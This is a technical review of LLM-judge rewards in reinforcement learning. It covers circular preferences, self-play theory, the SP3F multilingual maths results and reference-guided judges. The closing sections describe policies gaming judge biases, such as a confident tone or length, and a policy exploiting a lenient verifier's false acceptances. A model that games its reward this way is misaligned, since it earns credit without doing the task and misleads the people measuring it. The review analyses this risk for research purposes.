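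Win rates are also scores, so they don't reproduce the cycle either. They give A, B and C equal rewards and push the policy away from D, since the judge's only clear verdict is that D is worse than the others. Win rates also depend on which answers are in the group. If the policy starts to favour B, a group might contain A, two copies of B, and C. A now beats both copies of B and keeps its 2/3, each B falls to ½, and C falls to 1/3. The answer that beats the most common one gets the highest reward, so no answer in the cycle can dominate for long.

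### What self-play guarantees

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) treats this process as a game between two policies, each trying to produce answers that the judge prefers to the other's. The process leads to the game's solution, a minimax winner, which is a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the example, it is A, B and C in equal parts, with no D. Against this mix, A wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and is compared with itself the remaining third.

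A minimax winner always exists, even when no single answer beats all the others. Finding one would normally mean training two policies against each other, which tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough if its reward is its expected result against its own current answers. The proof relies on symmetry, since swapping two answers only changes the sign of the preference between them. Two players that start identical and learn by the same rule therefore stay identical.

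They show that the average of the policies over the whole run approaches a minimax winner. The error after T rounds is at most 2 × Reg(T)/T, where Reg(T) is the learner's regret, or how much worse it has done than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. For a no-regret learner, Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero. With a suitable step size, the error falls as 1/√T. It falls faster, roughly as 1/T, if one policy beats every other by a wider margin than any of the others beat each other. So allowing for cycles doesn't slow training much when there is a clear best policy.

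A practical GRPO run meets these conditions only in part:

- **Symmetry.** A judge with position bias breaks it, because its verdict depends on which answer comes first. Averaging both orders restores it exactly, which is a second reason to do so. Adding a correctness reward does not break it, since the difference in correctness between two answers also changes sign when they swap.
- **A no-regret learner.** The proof covers learning rules with known regret bounds. GRPO applied to a large neural network has no such bound. Swamy and colleagues treat common reinforcement learning algorithms as reasonable approximations.
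- **An averaged policy.** The main guarantee is for the average over the whole run, but people normally deploy a single checkpoint. In a cycle, that checkpoint could strongly favour whichever answer was ahead at the time. The practical version of their algorithm keeps the policy that does best on validation data.
- **Expected results.** The theoretical reward compares an answer with everything the policy might write. A group of eight provides only seven opponents, which makes the estimate noisy.

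Their experiments used small choice problems and simulated robots rather than language models. With three options in a cycle, self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training with a reward model typically settled on a single option. But when they reversed some verdicts at random, self-play did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks. A reward model averages out random errors over many comparisons, while win rates within a small group do so only to a limited extent.

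Sutawika and colleagues cite this theory when they call self-play provably robust to intransitive preferences. The theory gives good reason to expect that cycles won't disrupt training, but it doesn't show that the judge is right. If A, B and C form a cycle because the judge can't tell a correct solution from two wrong ones, the minimax winner includes all three.

### How often cycles occur

Xu and colleagues measured circular preferences by having a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time. Their main measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's three preferences contradict each other. They also measure smaller inconsistencies in the win probabilities. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers equal to GPT-4o's overall and gave GPT-4o a 68 per cent win rate over Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should have had the same win rate over Claude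 3 Opus, but it had 72 per cent.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were circular on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5 per cent when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they were circular on 21 to 23 per cent, whichever models it compared. A judge that chose at random would produce circular preferences 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance on this measure. The order of the answers affected at least one of its three comparisons on more than 96 per cent of the instructions.

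Judging each pair in both orders, rather than in one order chosen at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 per cent. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's, perhaps because that model's averaged preferences were so close to even that tiny differences decided the winner. Xu and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

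Few cycles may remain once order effects are removed. Zarei and colleagues looked only at sets of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair, and at most 1.7 per cent of these sets contained a cycle. But this filter left as few as 117 of 800 sets, and those were probably the easier ones. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where none of its preferences depended on order, so position bias isn't the only cause.

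Pointwise scoring avoids both problems, since it involves no order and scores can't form a cycle. But its verdicts often differ from pairwise ones. Across nine judges in *FairJudge*, the two were consistent on the same answers only 46 to 66 per cent of the time.

### Does a reference make the judge more consistent?

A reference seems to reduce circular preferences. Sutawika and colleagues applied the measure from Xu and colleagues to their own judge, GPT-4o-mini, with groups of different sizes. The judge was more consistent when it saw the reference at every size they tried, but circular preferences became more likely as the group grew, with or without the reference.

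Larger groups have more opportunities for a cycle, because three rollouts form only one set of three, while eight form 56. If each set had a 2 per cent chance of being circular, independently of the others, a group of eight would contain at least one cycle 68 per cent of the time. Halving that chance to 1 per cent would only lower the figure to 43 per cent. Any one cycle does limited damage, though, since reversing a single verdict in a group of eight changes the win rates of the two rollouts involved by 1/7 each and leaves the others unchanged.

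The reference probably helps because it gives the judge a single standard. If the judge ranks answers by how close they are to one text, its preferences can't form a cycle. The same would be true of a bad standard, such as always preferring the longer answer, so the drop in cycles is only weak evidence that the judge has become more accurate. Accuracy measured directly also improved overall with the reference, which is better evidence.

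It is unclear whether a reference also reduces position bias, and a direct test is hard to find. Sutawika and colleagues averaged over both orders but did not report how often the two verdicts disagreed. A reference might help, because judges seem to rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality, and a reference can reveal differences they would otherwise miss. But the judges that Zarei and colleagues tested were given the source article and still flipped on up to 53 per cent of pairs, and the article's place in the prompt influenced which summary they favoured.

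The audit suggested earlier for choosing references can answer the question for a particular judge. It already runs every pair in both orders, with and without the reference, so the only remaining step is to count the flips in each condition. Repeating the runs with the reference after the answers would also show whether its position in the prompt creates a separate bias.

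## A full training run: multilingual reasoning with English references

Sutawika and colleagues designed SP3F (Self-Play with Privileged Pairwise Feedback) for languages with little training text, such as Swahili. It combines most of the choices described so far in one training run.

### Few correct answers to learn from

The policy starts as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2024. On MGSM, a test of school-level word problems in many languages, it gets 40.6 per cent right in English and 0.8 per cent in Swahili. At that rate, at most about 6 per cent of groups of eight Swahili attempts at the same problem would contain a correct one. The training problems are harder than these because they come from mathematics competitions.

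Rewarding only correct answers can achieve very little here. In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 maths problems translated into 17 African languages, then measured the share of test problems each model solved at least once in 12 attempts. Training barely changed this share, which went from 9.1 to 9.2 per cent for the smallest model, from 19.2 to 19.4 for the middle one, and from 19.4 to 19.2 for the largest. The measure doesn't capture whether a model solves a problem more reliably, so it may understate what the models learned.

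The difficulty of the problems may matter as much as the language. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine small models on puzzles that a program can generate at any difficulty. Each type of puzzle started at its easiest level and got harder once the model solved more than 70 per cent of recent attempts. Training on Swahili puzzles raised Swahili scores on the same types of puzzle by 32.2 points on average, without a judge or a reference. But these models got a bonus for reasoning in English about the Swahili questions, and most training sets can't be made easier on demand. In SP3F, the set of problems is fixed and the model is asked to reason in Swahili.

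### One set of solutions, used twice

The problems come from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics with worked solutions in English. GPT-5-Nano translated the problems and solutions to produce a training set split equally among 18 languages, including English. Every example also keeps the original English solution. The policy learns to imitate the translated solution in the first stage of training, and the judge reads the English solution in the second stage.

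Sutawika and colleagues say the method needs no data in the target language, meaning no text originally written in it. It does need a good enough translator for that language, and translation errors will carry over into the first stage. The judge's reference stays in English, so it avoids these errors, but the judge still reads the problem in translation.

The first stage is ordinary supervised training, in which the policy learns to reproduce the translated solutions. It ran for 1,000 steps of 16 examples, or about 890 examples per language. The aim was to make correct answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find them. On MGSM, this worked best where it was needed least:

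| Language | Before training | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40.6% | 72.5% |
| Spanish | 28.2% | 41.6% |
| Bengali | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Swahili | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Telugu | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Supervised training can improve Swahili reasoning far more than SP3F's first stage did. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on Swahili reasoning averaged 67.0 per cent on five Swahili benchmarks, compared with 38.0 for a version fine-tuned on English. The base model was newer and the tests were different, but the result suggests that SP3F's first stage was too short, or used too little data, to solve the problem in the weakest languages. Most of the improvement in those languages came from reinforcement learning.

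### The reinforcement learning stage

Each rollout's reward is its win rate plus three verifiable rewards of 0 or 1, for accuracy, format and language. A rollout earns the format point if its final answer is inside a box, as is usual in maths datasets. It earns the language point if an automatic classifier finds that more than 70 per cent of the text is in the target language. The threshold is below 100 per cent because mathematical symbols don't count towards any language.

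The run uses Dr. GRPO for 500 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, and makes 896,000 judge calls in total. Responses are limited to 2,048 tokens.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, sees the problem in the target language, then the English solution, then the two rollouts. It is instructed to write an analysis and then pick the response closest to the solution in meaning and intent, with no ties allowed. The judge is therefore matching responses to the reference rather than using the reference to help judge them. Tests by Shi and colleagues suggest that matching is a reasonable choice for a modest judge on a task close to translation.

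When all eight Swahili rollouts are wrong but are written entirely in Swahili with boxed answers, only the win rate determines which of them the policy learns from.

### What each stage added

Sutawika and colleagues tested the model on two kinds of mathematics, including the harder, translated problems in MT Math100, and on reading comprehension (Belebele) and general knowledge (Global MMLU Lite). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the training languages that each test covers. "Checks only" means reinforcement learning with the three verifiable rewards and no judge.

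| Model | Overall | MGSM | MT Math100 | Belebele | Global MMLU Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.79 | 22.15 | 21.16 | 7.52 | 8.34 |
| After supervised training | 21.70 | 33.66 | 26.72 | 12.94 | 13.48 |
| Checks only | 57.79 | 65.34 | 44.50 | 68.18 | 53.15 |
| SP3F (checks and judge) | 61.91 | 72.50 | 56.84 | 67.54 | 50.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.87 | 66.36 | 52.12 | 56.79 | 48.20 |

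The verifiable rewards account for 36.1 of the 47.1 points gained on average, supervised training for 6.9 and the judge for 4.1. The judge raised scores on the two mathematics benchmarks, by 7.2 points on MGSM and 12.3 on MT Math100, but lowered them by 0.6 on Belebele and 2.4 on Global MMLU Lite. About three-quarters of the net loss on Global MMLU Lite came from Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Yoruba. All the training problems were mathematical, and Sutawika and colleagues suggest that stronger limits on how far the policy drifts might protect its other abilities.

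Most of the rise from 21.70 to 57.79 probably comes from the model learning to present its answers in the required form, which the format reward teaches, rather than from better reasoning. An answer counts only if it is in a box, and the starting model was almost certainly failing to put its answers in one. Belebele and Global MMLU Lite are multiple-choice tests with four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, yet the starting model scores 8 on each. On Belebele in English, a language it reads well, it scores only 3.7 per cent before training and 86.8 per cent after training with the checks.

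The same problem affects the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of the model. In Hindi, the Instruct model scores 5.9 per cent on Belebele but solves 43.8 per cent of the MT Math100 problems. In Afrikaans, which was not a training language, it scores 19.2 on Belebele, while SP3F scores 72.5. But the Instruct model scores 67.2 in Dutch, which is closely related to Afrikaans, and is only 3 points behind SP3F on the Afrikaans maths problems. The large gaps on the multiple-choice tests therefore reflect how the models present their answers more than their ability.

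The comparison is fairer on the maths tests because the Instruct model usually boxes its answers there. SP3F beats it by 6.1 points on MGSM and 4.7 on MT Math100, while the model trained with checks only is behind it on both. So on mathematics, at least, adding the judge raised the trained model's scores from below those of Alibaba's Instruct model to above them. The comparison is less fair in Swahili, where the Instruct model scores 0.8 per cent on MGSM but 18.0 when it first translates each question into English. SP3F scores 20.5 without translating.

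Translating first is generally a strong alternative that needs no training. It raises the Instruct model to 60.1 per cent on MT Math100 and 53.7 per cent on Global MMLU Lite, ahead of SP3F on both. But on MT Math100, only 59 per cent of its responses are mainly in the user's language, compared with 83 per cent for SP3F.

Sutawika and colleagues also emphasise that SP3F used about an eighth as much training data as the Instruct model, 125,000 examples against a million. However, Alibaba used its million examples to train a general assistant, while SP3F trained a model only to solve maths problems in 18 languages. The comparison also leaves out the 896,000 judge calls.

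### Where the judge helped most

If the judge helps mainly in groups with no correct rollout, it should help most in the languages where the policy is weakest. The per-language results mostly fit this. "Fidelity" in the table is the share of responses that are at least 70 per cent in the target language.

| Language | MGSM, checks only | MGSM, SP3F | MT Math100, checks only | MT Math100, SP3F | Fidelity on MT Math100, checks only | Fidelity on MT Math100, SP3F |
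|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 14.3 | 34.1 | 12.6 | 35.9 | 97.2 | 68.2 |
| Swahili | 12.2 | 20.5 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 96.0 | 77.4 |
| Bengali | 53.5 | 68.2 | 29.9 | 48.1 | 88.9 | 74.6 |
| German | 75.1 | 82.7 | 52.4 | 62.0 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 91.0 | 93.1 | 61.6 | 67.8 | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy in Telugu more than doubled on both tests, but on MT Math100 the policy became much less likely to answer in Telugu. Fidelity fell in six of the 17 languages (Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Swahili, Telugu and Thai) and held steady or rose in the other 11. Accuracy rose by about 18 points on average in those six languages and about 10 points in the other 11. Some of the improvement in the weakest languages may therefore come from switching to a stronger language, presumably English.

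The reward gives the policy an incentive to switch to English when it can solve a hard problem in English but not in, say, Telugu. Switching gains the accuracy point and loses the language point, so the checks alone give the same total either way. But a correct solution will usually win more of the judge's comparisons, and the judge isn't instructed to penalise the wrong language. Dobler and colleagues found that rewarding reasoning in English rather than in the language of the question gave higher average scores, with larger advantages in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, so switching can improve accuracy.

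Language switching can't explain all of the gains, since on MGSM the policy stayed in Telugu and Bengali in every response and still gained 19.8 and 14.7 points, respectively. Lower fidelity could also mean that solutions contain more symbols and fewer words, since the classifier counts only words. A practitioner who needs answers in the user's language could give the language reward more weight, or apply the win-rate reward only to rollouts that receive the language reward.

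Without the judge, the checks alone raised Swahili's MGSM score from 0.6 per cent after supervised training to 12.2, which is striking because nearly every group of Swahili rollouts must have been all wrong at first. Training on 18 languages together probably helped. Dobler and colleagues found that training on English puzzles alone raised Swahili scores by 17.3 points on the same types of puzzle, so a policy can apply what it learns from its successes in one language to another.

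### Testing the judge by swapping answers

To find out how the reference affects the judge, Sutawika and colleagues took solutions from the policy after supervised training and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then separated the reasoning from the final answers and recombined the parts. A judge that compared only final answers would do well on the first kind of pair below and no better than chance on the other two.

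| The judge should prefer | Over | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | Unsound reasoning, wrong answer | 85.77% | 76.42% |
| Sound reasoning, right answer | Unsound reasoning, right answer | 77.16% | 81.08% |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | Unsound reasoning, wrong answer | 59.90% | 46.53% |

"Sound" here means only that the reasoning originally led to a correct answer. Some of the "sound" reasoning may have reached that answer by luck, and some of the "unsound" reasoning may have been fine until the last line, so we can't expect any judge to score 100 per cent.

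The first row covers the ordinary case, in which one solution is right and the other is wrong. The reference adds 9.4 points here, but the judge matters least for these pairs in training because the accuracy reward already separates the two solutions.

In the second row, the reference lowers accuracy by 3.9 points. Besides the reasons suggested earlier, the way the test was built may have contributed. The worse solutions attach a right answer to unsound reasoning, so the steps lead to one number and the box holds another. A judge with no reference can pick the better solution just by noticing this mismatch. That would explain why the reference-free judge does better here than in the first row, where each solution's steps lead to its own boxed answer, even though one of those answers is wrong.

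The third row resembles the groups that SP3F is meant to help, in which every answer is wrong but some reasoning is better. The reference raises accuracy by 13.4 points, from slightly below chance to 59.90 per cent. Here the visible contradiction is in the sound solution, which now ends in an answer that its steps don't support, while the unsound solution may be perfectly consistent. A judge that penalises contradictions would choose the wrong solution, which may be why the reference-free judge falls below 50 per cent.

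If the breaks help in the second row about as much as they hurt in the third, the average of the two rows roughly measures how well each judge recognises sound reasoning. That average is 68.5 per cent with the reference and 63.8 per cent without it. By this measure, the reference helps by about 5 points, less than the third row suggests but more than the second does.

Even with the reference, 59.90 per cent is a weak signal, since guessing gives 50. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight has sound reasoning until an error at the end, while the other seven have earlier errors. With the reference, its expected win rate is about 0.60, so its advantage averages +0.10. Without the reference, its advantage averages −0.03, so training would push slightly against the best attempt. If the verdicts were independent, chance alone would typically move the win rate in any one group by 0.13 to 0.19 in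 either direction. A small push in the right direction can still add up, but only over many of the run's 16,000 groups.

However, few rollouts in training will look like the spliced solutions, because a policy that reasons soundly usually gets the answer right. The test leaves out the more common comparison, between two intact wrong solutions, one of which got further before it failed. Researchers could test this by marking where each solution first goes wrong, then checking how often the judge prefers the one whose first mistake comes later.

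### How much of the gain comes from the reference

The judge's overall gain of 4.1 points combines the effect of having any judge with the effect of showing it the reference. To separate these effects, Sutawika and colleagues trained a second model with the same judge but no reference. The two models averaged 64.6 and 63.5 per cent, as reported at the start.

The 64.6 does not match SP3F's 61.91 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain why, but the scores for individual languages in its appendix account for the difference. Nine languages appear in all four tests: Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Averaging SP3F's scores over those nine reproduces its figure on every test. The main results use every language available for each test, including Telugu and Yoruba, which lower the average.

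The appendix also makes it possible to calculate the missing baseline, the model trained with checks only, for the same nine languages:

| Reward | Average | MGSM | MT Math100 | Belebele | Global MMLU Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 60.6 | 68.7 | 45.5 | 72.4 | 55.7 |
| Checks and judge without reference | 63.5 | 74.2 | 53.6 | 71.5 | 54.7 |
| Checks and judge with reference | 64.6 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 72.7 | 53.7 |

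If the reference-free figures cover the same languages, the judge adds 2.9 points on average without the reference, and the reference adds another 1.1. So nearly three-quarters of the judge's contribution did not depend on the reference. The reference helps most on MT Math100, where it adds 3.2 points. It adds about 1 point on MGSM and Belebele and lowers the score by 1 point on Global MMLU Lite.

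Differences this small could be due to chance in training. The paper reports one figure for each judge, with no repeated runs or error bars. Each score averages eight responses per question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The tournament experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest that this variation can be large. Leaving out Telugu and Yoruba may also hide some of the benefit, since the reference should help most in languages the judge reads poorly.

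The two judges' prompts differ in more than the reference. The judge with the reference has to pick the response closest in meaning to the solution, while the other has to pick the preferable response and gets no criteria. The other judge's prompt also includes a statement that it will receive the correct solution, apparently left over from the version with the reference, but no solution follows. This judge may use part of its analysis to discuss the omission, or treat one of the responses as the solution. Shi and colleagues' control, which kept the same criteria but removed the reference, would have been a cleaner comparison and might have narrowed the gap further.

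### The reference-free judge's own preference

Finally, Sutawika and colleagues had the reference-free judge compare the two trained models' answers. It preferred those of the model trained with the reference, even though the other model had trained on this judge's verdicts. They take this as a sign that the preferred model's answers are better, and that it did not merely learn the quirks of a judge that sees a reference.

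It does count against the worry that a policy could earn reward from a privileged judge by copying features that matter only beside the reference, such as the order of steps in the English solution. A judge that can't see the reference would have no basis for favouring those features in themselves.

But both judges are GPT-4o-mini, which probably has the same biases under either prompt, such as favoring length or a confident tone. A policy could exploit those biases and win both comparisons without solving more problems. The English solutions may also have a polished style that the judge favors whether or not it sees those solutions. Preferences from human readers of Swahili or Bengali, or from an unrelated judge, would be stronger evidence. For now, the accuracy scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the judge's preferences, and on those the reference leads by 1.1 points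 in a single pair of runs.

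## Does a better-informed judge train a better model?

Two other groups have run comparisons like SP3F's, training one policy with a judge that sees a reference and another with a judge that doesn't. Shi and colleagues found gains of 2 to 6 points on open-ended instructions in their main experiment. Aggarwal and colleagues found little or no gain in mathematics, although the reference made their main judge far more accurate.

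### Models that judge their own answers

Shi and colleagues tested two models, each of which judged its own answers. One was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The other was Qwen2.5-7B-SFT, which they made by fine-tuning Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on a public set of instructions and answers. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote reference answers for the 60,000 instructions in UltraFeedback, a common training set. Writing them cost about $40.

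Each model first learned to reproduce the references. It then wrote five answers to every instruction and compared all ten pairs, which took 600,000 verdicts. Finally, it was trained with DPO on the best and worst answers. One version used the RefEval prompt, which shows the judge the reference, and the other used the control prompt, which doesn't.

The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a strong language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The models in the last five rows started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate the references, and differ only in how their DPO pairs were chosen. ROUGE counts the words and word pairs that an answer shares with the reference, and BERTScore uses a small language model to measure how similar the two texts are. ArmoRM is a reward model trained on preference data, and it does not use the reference.

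| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO with judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO with judge and reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
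| Then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Letting the judge see the reference added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard for Llama, and 4.9 and 2.3 for Qwen. The margins of error are under 1 point on AlpacaEval but 2 to 3 points on Arena-Hard, so Qwen's 2.3 could be chance. These margins don't include the variation between training runs. Each method's scores are also the best from several values of DPO's constant β, which adds some luck to every figure.

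Most of the improvement came from the earlier step of imitating the references. Averaged over the four columns, scores rose by 46.5 points from start to finish. Imitation accounts for 27.9 of those points, judging without a reference for 14.2, and showing the judge the reference for 4.4. The two uses of the references together contributed about 32 points, about 86% of which came from imitation. Someone who has paid for references but can use them in only one way should probably train the model to imitate them.

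In the last comparison, the judge without a reference had just trained on the references for these same instructions during the imitation stage, so it may have remembered part of them. A judge that had never seen them might have done worse, which would have made the reference look more valuable.

ROUGE and BERTScore also use the reference, yet both did worse in every column than the judge without a reference. A policy that only learned to share the reference's wording would have done well under ROUGE, so the judge with a reference must have rewarded more than shared wording. ArmoRM roughly matched the judge with a reference without using references itself. This suggests that references can replace the preference data behind a reward model, which is useful when a practitioner has references but no preference data.

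The Llama policy gained more from the reference than the Qwen policy did, and the Llama judge also gained more than the Qwen judge in the accuracy tests. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the judges used in training were different versions from those in the accuracy tests.

### Weaker references and different tasks

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. The model trained by a judge with references beat the one trained by a judge without them by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval (44.4 against 42.6) and by 16.6 on Arena-Hard (58.3 against 41.7). They conclude that the method helps even when the references are weaker.

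The 16.6-point gap probably overstates the benefit of weak references. After the imitation stage, DPO without a reference gained 13.9 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.0 on Arena-Hard, where the corresponding run with DeepSeek-V3 had gained 11.6. That one small gain accounts for most of the gap. It would be strange if a weaker reference helped the judge three times as much as a stronger one. The 1.8-point gap on AlpacaEval seems a better estimate, though it also comes from a single pair of runs.

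To see where the reference helped, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the benchmark instructions into four types. Both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, Llama still gained considerably but Qwen gained less. The researchers attribute this difference to Llama's more extensive post-training, which they say a judge needs to make good use of a reference on open-ended tasks.

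The gains in coding and mathematics make sense, because good answers to such questions share a lot of content. However, both models gained less on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval in the main experiment, even though Arena-Hard has a larger share of these questions. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so this is only a mild contradiction.

A bigger worry is that language models also scored the benchmarks. An older version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. DeepSeek-V3's answers score 84.8 and 94.9 with these judges, far above either trained model. Any training that makes a policy more like DeepSeek-V3 is therefore likely to raise its score, even if people would not find the answers more useful. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, which removes one bias the judges may share, but not a bias toward a certain tone or layout.

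### Sixteen points of accuracy and no better policy

The mathematics experiments of Aggarwal and colleagues avoid this problem because a program can check the final answers to the test questions. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 3,000 problems whose answers are too complicated for a rule-based checker. A pointwise judge reasoned about each rollout, then marked it 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

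The prompts with and without the reference were almost identical, which makes this a cleaner comparison than SP3F's. The reference was only a final answer, such as a formula, not a worked solution. The judge could use it to check whether a rollout had reached the correct answer, but not how much progress a failed attempt had made.

The researchers tried three judges: Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy; the larger Qwen3-32B; and a Qwen3-32B they had trained to judge this policy's rollouts. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions. Before training, the average was 35.20.

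| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Difference | Difference leaving out HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.84 | 40.70 | +1.86 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.88 | 41.16 | −0.72 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.41 | 43.24 | −0.17 | +0.6 |

The last column leaves out the HMMT 2024 competition, whose scores look unreliable. The researchers describe each score as an average over 16 attempts per question, but all six of these policies scored exactly 23.3, 26.7, 30.0 or 33.3, which are the values that a single attempt at 30 questions would give. With only one attempt per question, one lucky answer would add 3.3 points. Without HMMT 2024, the small judge's gain shrinks by more than half and the trained judge's small loss becomes a small gain. None of these differences is large enough to show that the reference helped or hurt.

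The reference had a much larger effect on the judge. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 points, from about 72 to 88 per cent if we combine the paper's separate comparisons. After the judge was trained, its accuracy was 92 per cent with the reference and about 82 per cent without it.

The measured 16-point gap in accuracy may be slightly too large. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled each test response as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the same reference answer that the judge saw. If the reference was wrong, a judge that followed it still counted as right. This must have happened sometimes, because some of the problems came from a collection in which the reference is just the answer that a model gave in at least five of eight attempts. But it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

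Showing the judge the reference didn't raise the policy's average score in other runs from the same paper either. On easier training problems, the policy trained with the trained judge averaged 41.18 without the reference and 40.87 with it. A different policy, the Llama-based OctoThinker-8B, averaged 15.08 either way with Qwen3-1.7B as its judge.

The clearest difference favours the judge without a reference. Qwen3-1.7B can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first, and the scores above are for answers with reasoning. Without it, the policy whose trained judge saw no reference averaged 31.30, against 28.29 for the policy whose trained judge saw one, and it scored higher on all five competitions. Training used this shorter mode, so these scores may be the more direct measure of what the policies learned. This is still one pair of runs, but it makes a hidden benefit from the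 reference less plausible.

Huang and colleagues got a 4-point gain when they used the reference as an opponent, but the judging format also changed, so we can't tell whether the gain came from giving the judge more information.

### What accuracy does to the reward

A simple model shows how a judge could become much more accurate without producing a better policy. Suppose a group of N rollouts has a true order from best to worst, and the judge gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. The best rollout ought to win every comparison, so its expected win rate is p. The worst ought to lose every comparison, so it wins only when the judge is wrong, and its expected win rate is 1 − p. The expected gap between them is

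p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The same reasoning works for the rollouts in between. The rollout in place k ought to beat the N − k below it and lose to the k − 1 above it, so

expected win rate = [ (N − k) × p + (k − 1) × (1 − p) ] / (N − 1)

Subtracting the group's mean of one half and rearranging gives

expected advantage = (2p − 1) × (N + 1 − 2k) / (2(N − 1))

The second factor is the advantage that a perfect judge would give. A judge that makes random errors therefore shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 2p − 1, without changing their order or proportions. As long as p is above one half, the policy moves in the right direction on average. A more accurate judge moves it faster, much as a higher learning rate would.

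This factor can be calculated for the two most relevant kinds of pair in SP3F's answer-swapping test:

| Pair | 2p − 1 without reference | 2p − 1 with reference |
|---|---|---|
| One sound and right, one unsound and wrong | +0.53 | +0.72 |
| Both answers wrong, one with sound reasoning | −0.07 | +0.20 |

For the first kind of pair, the reference strengthens an already correct signal by about 35 per cent. (Under standard GRPO the increase would be only about 19 per cent in a group of eight, because dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets it.) For the second kind, the reference changes the signal from negative to positive. This matters much more, even though the gain in accuracy is only 4 points larger, because no amount of extra training would make a judge with a negative factor useful.

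The argument also applies to pointwise judges. If the judge is right with probability p about both correct and incorrect rollouts, a correct rollout has an expected reward of p and an incorrect one 1 − p, so the gap is again 2p − 1. For Qwen3-32B, the reference would have raised this gap from about 0.44 to 0.76, but even the smaller gap is a strong signal favoring correct rollouts.

Training was also long enough for a policy trained on the weaker signal to catch up. The policy trained for up to 1,000 steps with batches of 32. If a batch means 32 problems, it could have gone through its 3,000 problems more than ten times. By then, the problems or the model's size may have limited its score, rather than the judge. The smallest judge's result fits this explanation. Training with Qwen3-1.7B as the judge and no reference raised the score from 35.20 to 38.84, although the judge had no more knowledge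 than the policy.

### Errors that don't average out

Real judges don't make their errors independently, so two judges with the same accuracy can give the same rollout different advantages. In a group of eight, if a judge gets about 75 per cent of the pairs right and makes its mistakes at random, the worst rollout has an expected win rate of 0.25 and an advantage of −0.25. A second judge ranks seven of the rollouts perfectly but always prefers the eighth, which is the worst, because it sounds confident. It gets 7 of the 28 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is also 75 per cent, but the worst rollout wins every comparison and has an advantage of +0.5, the highest in the group.

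More training averages out the first judge's mistakes but reinforces the second's. As the policy learns to sound confident, more pairs will contain the confident tone that misleads the second judge, and that judge's accuracy will fall below the 75 per cent measured at the start.

The small verifier from Aggarwal and colleagues that made Qwen3-4B-Base worse may be a case of this. It agreed with people on 83 per cent of the disputed answers, but the policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 12.5 to 0.4. The verifier rejected only about 7 per cent of the correct answers in the disputed set, but about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, and a policy can exploit that kind of error.

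The same verifier did no damage when the training problems mostly had numerical answers. The policy reached 29.93, between the 28.67 it reached with math-verify and the 30.45 it reached with a strong judge. The verifier also did no harm to Qwen3-1.7B, which improved from 35.20 to 37.67 on hard-to-check problems. That run included a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which the run that went wrong lacked, but the two runs also differed in many other ways. An agreement rate measured once on one set of answers can't be used to predict which of these outcomes a training run will have.

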